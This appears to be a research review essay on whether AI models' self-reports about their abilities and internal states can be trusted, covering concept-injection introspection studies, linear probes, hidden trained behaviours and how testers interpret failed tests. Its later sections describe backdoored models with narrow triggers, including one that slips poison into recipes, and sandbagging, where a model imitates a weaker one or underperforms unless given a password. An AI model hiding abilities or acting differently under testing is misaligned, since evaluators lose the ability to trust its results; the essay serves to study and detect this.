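Questions with obvious answers are a weak control for whether an intervention makes a model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed them before asking the model about them. When the prompt included a document explaining how AI introspection could work, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. On factual questions with obvious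 answers, injection changed that probability by less than 0.2 percentage points.

That contrast isn't decisive, because a general push toward "yes" could also produce it. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the model gave "yes" a 1 in 100,000 chance on an obvious question, the same increase in odds would raise that chance only to 0.08%. Lindsey's unrelated questions have a similar weakness, because a push toward "yes" could flip an uncertain answer about injection without changing a firm "no".

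The more ambiguous questions in *Latent Introspection* are a better control. A push of that size would raise a probability of 50% to about 99%, but on questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the average moved by at most eight points. The injection therefore didn't push all answers equally. But it moved the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts these answers moved more than the answers about injection.

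Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Some information about the concept evidently survived, though they accept that the pattern may have persisted without the model recognizing it as an injection. The results depended heavily on the prompt. Without the document, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document made detection worse.

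In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used control questions that closely resemble the real one. They tested two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%, depending on where they injected the pattern. Neither model reported one in the sham trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

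They then asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as when asked about itself, so its reports at those layers can't count as self-knowledge. At other layers, it said yes more often about itself. But at one of these, it also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands.

The models were also poor at identifying the injected thought. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. The researchers conclude that the models can sometimes detect that something unusual has happened, then make up what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a change in themselves and invent the reason.

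*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, gives stronger evidence that detection isn't just the injection pushing the model towards "yes". If it were, injecting the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but injecting the opposite difference should push the model towards "no". In Gemma 3 27B, both injections triggered detection for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts. The researchers also traced detection to one group of internal components and found that naming the concept relies mostly on others.

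The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, reported injections more often in injected trials than in sham trials only after developers had trained it to prefer some responses over others.

Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers take this as evidence of a hidden ability, but the change may mostly have made Gemma more likely to say yes. The new rates give a d′ (a measure of detection ability that accounts for false alarms) of about 1.8. The original d′ would also have been about 1.8 if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which could easily show up as zero in a limited number of trials. The better evidence is that a small trained addition to the model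 raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

### Real changes against shams

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight smaller open models. He altered part of a model's activity, for example by replacing it with a random pattern, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Besides sham trials, his controls included random disturbances and a separate copy of the model that was given only the visible text. The random disturbances test whether a model detected the particular change or just some disruption, but he matched the amount of disruption closely in only one model.

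In 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials from two of the models, the yes-or-no reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, almost exactly chance. A smaller run with all eight models also showed no detection. The two models' activity did contain the information, since linear probes on it told real changes from shams with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After special training, one of the models answered all 200 test trials correctly.

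The result shows that the reports were useless to anyone relying on them, but the models may still have had some access to the change. In essentially every trial, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, which guarantees an AUROC of 0.5 whatever information it has. Its stated confidence was lower after real changes, with an AUROC of 0.647 (a d′ of about 0.5), so its bias toward answering "no change" was hiding some sensitivity. The drop in confidence may still be a general effect of disturbing the model rather than a sign that it detected the change.

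Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara tested much smaller models and changed their activity in different ways. The wording of the question may matter too, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would also have found almost nothing if they had asked only the plain question.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it with training. Without that training, the model's reports hardly exceeded those in the control trials, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

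The gap also appears with quantization, a routine change that stores a model's weights with less precision to make it less expensive to run. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models whether they were quantized, and the answers weren't reliable. Yet linear probes could tell the quantized and unquantized versions apart almost perfectly from their internal activity. Training taught a model to report its version, but this failed with quantization methods that weren't used in training, so the model had learned to recognize particular methods rather than quantization in general.

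### Reports of hidden behaviour

Self-description can help uncover behaviour that a model has learned but rarely shows. For example, ordinary testing could easily miss a model that answers in French only when the prompt contains a rare marker. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned from training examples, but this ability is very limited when only a narrow trigger sets the behaviour off.

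Kutsyk and Zieliński tested seven models with hidden behaviour and one without. For each, they trained a small add-on that keeps the activity associated with the model's training examples switched on while the model answers general questions. The questions, such as whether anything about the model's responses is unusual, never mention the hidden behaviour.

The test consisted of 100 questions, each asked five times. A question counted as a success if any of its five answers described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an older method that uses one add-on for every model. The add-on also cut the share of answers that named a wrong behaviour from 59% to 29%. Scoring the best of five raises the success rates, and an auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't tell which of the five answers is right.

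The add-on might only have been summarizing the training examples, so Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it on the French-switching model at five stages of its training. The examples were the same each time, but the model had learned the behaviour to different degrees. The success rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned to switch languages and above 50% once it had learned to. The reports therefore depended on the model as well as the data, at least for this behaviour. They still differ greatly from spontaneous self-description, because the add-on supplies the relevant activity.

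Some reports went beyond the training examples. One model that had learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes also began to give dangerous advice on other topics when the prompt mentioned the sea. With the add-on, it described "adding a dash of danger to my replies". The published counts of such general descriptions are too high, since human raters agreed with the AI judge on only about 30% of the answers it had labelled as general. But even a vague report gives an auditor something to test. They could ask for the same advice with and without a mention of the sea and check whether only the prompt that mentions it gets a dangerous answer.

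## What to conclude when the description and the test disagree

Suppose a model says it can tell which of two lines is longer, then scores 50% on a two-choice test. The score suggests the claim is false, but the wording, the answer format or an image that arrived too small could also explain it. It is harder to know what to conclude when a model denies an ability it may have. If the model always acts as though it lacks the ability, asking more questions can't reveal it.

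### The model claims an ability and fails

Before concluding that the ability is absent, the tester can rule out simpler explanations, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. Confirm in the harness's log that the picture or tool result reached the model.
2. Reword the question and make the task very easy, to check that the model understands what to do.
3. Keep the answer format but take out the hard part, to see whether the format is the obstacle.
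4. Enlarge the important detail, or give the same facts as text. If the model now succeeds, the problem is in reading the picture.
5. Test the parts of the task separately.

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) ran several of these checks on a puzzle. The model sees up to eight cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour and other details, and must pick a set that stays within budget and contains only compatible cards. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but it chose a valid set in only 19.75% of eight-card puzzles. Its score rose to 33.5% when it received the facts as text, so trouble with the picture explains only part of the failure.

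The answer format wasn't the obstacle either, at least for the smaller models given this check. When Dai and colleagues described the right cards and asked only for their labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.25% when it had to find the set itself.

When tested on one kind of rule at a time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the rules about colour and type 95.25% of the time, the budgets 49.5% and the compatibility rules 29.75%. When all the rules applied together, it met them 13.25% of the time. The paper calls its main finding an "integration gap", meaning that models can recover the facts but not combine them. But if the model's success on each kind of rule were independent, it would meet all three 14% of the time (0.9525 × 0.495 × 0.2975). Weak arithmetic and weak compatibility checks may therefore be enough to explain this model's score. The comparison is rough, because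 dropping rules also makes more answers valid.

Some questions about pictures require knowledge as well as sight. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives a sequence of tests for wrong answers to these questions. In one example, a model given a picture of a Pale Tussock Moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, says it is native to the east coast of North America. The tester asks whether the picture shows a Pale Tussock Moth, then repeats the question with three wrong names. To pass, the model has to say yes to the right name and no to the others. A model guessing yes or no at random would pass one time in 16.

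If the model recognizes the moth, the tester repeats the original question with the moth's name in it. A right answer now means the model knew the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, Vo and colleagues classify the fact as unknown. If the model didn't recognize the moth, a sharper photograph may help. To study that failure, Vo and colleagues took pictures a model had recognized and degraded them until it could no longer recognize them.

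Across four open-weight models, between 51% and 64% of the questions about plants and animals were classified as unknown facts. The models answered another 13% to 21% correctly once they were told the species. These shares don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank picture. "Unknown fact" is also a leftover category, so it may include failures of recognition. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might tell the moth from three other insects without recognizing it precisely enough to recall where it lives.

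If the model still fails after all these checks, the tester has good evidence against the claim, but only for tasks like the ones in the test. The model may still have an ability too weak to detect with the number of trials run.

### The information is there but the answer doesn't use it

A model can also fail a test even though its internal activity contains the information it needs. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a shape in one picture and asked models which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. They also compared the model's internal activity for the marked shape with its activity for each of the four options, and counted the most similar option as the answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

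| Model | Shapes | Answered directly | Reasoned in writing first | Internal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Familiar | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Familiar | 72.7% | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squiggles | 40.2% | 42.9% | 89.3% |

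For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between the internal comparison and the better of the two kinds of answer was 0.1 percentage points for familiar shapes and 29 for squiggles. The pattern was the same but weaker for photographs, where its gap was 3.3 points for marked points on parts with a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, and 13.7 for places without a name, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame.

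Shahgir and colleagues think the models match names instead of appearances. To test this, they taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that never required it to compare two pictures. Its score on matching squiggles rose from 29% to 86% with the names of ordinary objects, 70% with people's names and 63% with random strings. In its written reasoning, for example, the model would label both the marked shape and option D as bricks, then choose D.

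Training, like names, can close the gap. After training on 1,000 pairs of pictures, the same model matched 98.7% of new squiggles and 99% of simple mazes, which it hadn't seen in training. It did worse on complicated mazes.

The internal comparison has some advantages over the model. The researchers specified which regions to compare, whereas the model had to find the labels, and they report the best result from any layer. But the models found the labels well enough when the shapes were familiar, so this can't explain most of the gap. The original failures show that the models couldn't reliably match squiggles when asked, but not that they had failed to take in the shapes.

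In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that accept sound and video, and tested a remedy that needs no access to the model's internal activity. They asked the model to describe the recording in words, then answer the question given both the recording and that description. This raised performance by an average of 7.29% across seven models.

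The gain seems to come from more than the extra writing. On one benchmark of questions about sound and pictures, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 43.8% when it answered directly, 44.2% when it got a second chance to think and 49.6% when it described the sound first. But on questions about music, the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did better with a second chance to think (55.7%) than with a description (50.9%). Asking for a description also hints to the model that the sound matters, which may be part of why it helps.

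When a model fails a test of sight or hearing, a good follow-up is to ask it to describe the image or recording and then answer again. If it describes a recording correctly and then answers correctly, it didn't fail the first time because it couldn't hear. The tester should still change the recording and check that the description changes too, because a model can describe something it never received.

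### What a linear probe proves

A tester with access to a model's internal activity can train a linear probe on it. Probes often find information that the model's answers lack. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which of several dots a line pointed to. The model was off by four to six dots on average. A linear probe on the part of the model that processes pictures was off by 0.7 dots.

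*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used slightly more complex probes on pictures like the five-legged puma, and looked at cases where a model had given the familiar count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for a small Qwen model and 62.5% for a larger one, the probes favoured the true count partway through the network and the familiar count later on.

A successful probe proves that the information is present in a form that a simple calculation can extract. It doesn't prove that the model has the ability being tested, partly because the probe has training for the task that the model lacks. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified requests by the kinds of ability they called for. The probe was right and the model's own answer wrong for 29.6% of requests, while the reverse happened for 3.6%. But the researchers had trained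 the probes for this task and gave the model only four examples.

The probe may also have learned to do the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) suggests checking for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's activity can't contain these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorizing. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that identified parts of speech from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a probe on random representations, but much more selective. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones.

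Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, the researcher has to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for whether a model regards a statement as true. They broke the activity of Gemma-2-9B into small components and ranked these twice, first by how much the probe relied on them and then by how much the model's answer did. Only about 12% of the top components were on both lists. Removing components on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for components that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

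The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues chose the components using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared components then changed 12% of answers, and removing the probe's own components changed 8.5%. So the model did use some of what the probe read, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

Another approach is to copy the internal activity from a run with one picture into a run with another. If the answer moves towards the first picture's answer, the copied activity affects the answer. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that this worked more often than with control pictures in the early and middle layers, but less consistently near the end of the network.

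A failed probe proves even less. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that a linear calculation can't recover. The probe may also have had too few examples to learn from. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with four possible colours in which a probe with little training data was right 55% of the time and the model itself 90%.

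### The model doesn't mention something it can report

When a model doesn't mention an object or a problem, testers sometimes conclude that it didn't notice. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this inference with 48 pictures, mostly chest X-rays, onto which he had pasted a yellow star or a faint disc. He asked four models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial.

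The models mentioned the disc 0% to 70% of the time when counting ribs, depending on the model, and 67% to 96% of the time when giving a full description. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs but reported it in nearly every full description.

Asking the models to report anything artificial may have led them to invent objects, so Shin also showed them pictures with nothing added. When asked for a full description, GPT-4o reported an object in 36% of these pictures and the Claude models in at most 18%. Sensitivity (d′) in the full descriptions ranged from 1.38 to 2.32, so all four models could tell the altered pictures from the originals to a useful degree.

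The omissions can be much more serious than a star. In written descriptions of scans, Shin paired a lung nodule with a dangerous second finding, such as air trapped under pressure around the lung. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding 8% of the time when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and nearly always when asked for all significant findings.

One fair objection is that these models were only doing what the user asked. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason, as in the famous experiment where viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The comparison goes too far if it implies that the models failed to notice the object, since they may have noticed it without mentioning it. The full descriptions show that the same model could report the object from the same picture when the request allowed for it, but not whether it had noticed the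 object while counting.

Claude Opus 4.8, however, mentioned the dangerous finding in 96% of 24 cases, even when the instructions forbade it to mention anything except the nodule. One way for a tester to follow up is to show the same model the same input in a new conversation and ask it to report everything important. If it still doesn't mention the object, a forced choice can reveal more, just as models often recognized words they couldn't name. Both tests need some items without the object, to catch a model that reports one every time.

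A second model can help a user who needs the missing information. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original scan descriptions and GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, none of which mentioned the dangerous finding. Sonnet caught all 24 omissions and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that had no second finding. This shows that the information was in the input, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o mini could have reported it.

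### The model denies an ability

When a model wrongly denies that it can do something, a forced-choice test is often an easy way to expose the mistake, as with blindsight patients. A score clearly above chance shows that the denial was wrong.

A score at chance is more ambiguous, because a model that has the ability can still answer as if it didn't. Mahran proves this with an argument about which inputs a model can tell apart. Four inputs are enough: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Suppose model A perceives only colour. It sorts the inputs into two groups, red and blue, and can't tell apart the inputs within a group. Mahran calls this sorting a *partition*. Model B perceives both colour and shape, so it puts each input in its own group.

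The tester shows each picture and asks for the shape:

| Picture | Model A | Model B, trying | Model B, imitating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Circle | Circle | Circle |
| Red square | Circle | Square | Circle |
| Blue circle | Square | Circle | Square |
| Blue square | Square | Square | Square |

We can write a model's reply to picture s as:

reply(s) = E(P(s))

Here P(s) is what the model perceives and E is the rule that turns that perception into a reply. For model A, P(red circle) and P(red square) are both just "red", so both pictures must get the same reply. If A's self-description is that it can tell circles from squares, the tester can refute it by showing A both pictures, because one of the replies must be wrong.

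Model B has an option that A lacks. It can ignore the shape, a step we can call h, and then apply A's rule:

reply of B = E_A(h(P_B(s))) = E_A(P_A(s)) = reply of A

This holds for all four pictures. If B claims it can't tell circles from squares and answers this way, its replies are the same as those of a model that really can't. The tester can repeat the pictures or change their order, but nothing in the replies will distinguish B from A. Behaviour can therefore refute a model's claim to have an ability, but it can refute a denial only if the model shows the ability, as B would by answering all four correctly.

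The result also depends on what the tester notices. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge marks worked solutions by looking only at the final answer. Such a judge can't tell a model that follows the reasoning from one that ignores it, and harder problems won't help unless the judge also reads the reasoning.

The argument assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. Real tests rarely meet this assumption, because chatbots choose words partly at random and some carry over information from earlier conversations. Randomness gives model A a chance to pass by luck. If it answers "circle" to red pictures with probability q, it gets both red pictures right with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. With five trials of each picture, its chance of getting all ten right is at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

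The argument for the general result about over-claims also assumes exhaustive testing, which is easy with four pictures but impossible with every photograph or sentence a user might send. In practice, a tester can miss the one pair that a model confuses. But a tester can refute a claim about a particular pair by testing just that pair.

The sharp groups are also a simplification, since a model may partly distinguish two inputs. The proof shows only that a model could imitate a weaker one, which would require knowing how the weaker model would answer. It doesn't show that any model does this. Lack of ability is still the most likely explanation for most failed tests, but concluding that a model lacks an ability means assuming that it was trying. Models may also act differently when they recognize a test, so we have to assume that this didn't affect the result.

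Researchers can check whether a model was trying by changing the model itself. Mahran describes experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark when the researchers had told the models to do badly, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability.

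Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the ability back without the password. This is decent evidence that the models already had the ability, because a few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from nothing. With thousands of examples, the models might have learned the skill from the further training.

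Either method can show that a denial was false. If neither raises the score, the ability may be absent, or the model may be hiding it in a way these methods don't disrupt. The tester can then report which prompts, formats and training the model failed with, and how large an ability the test could have missed.
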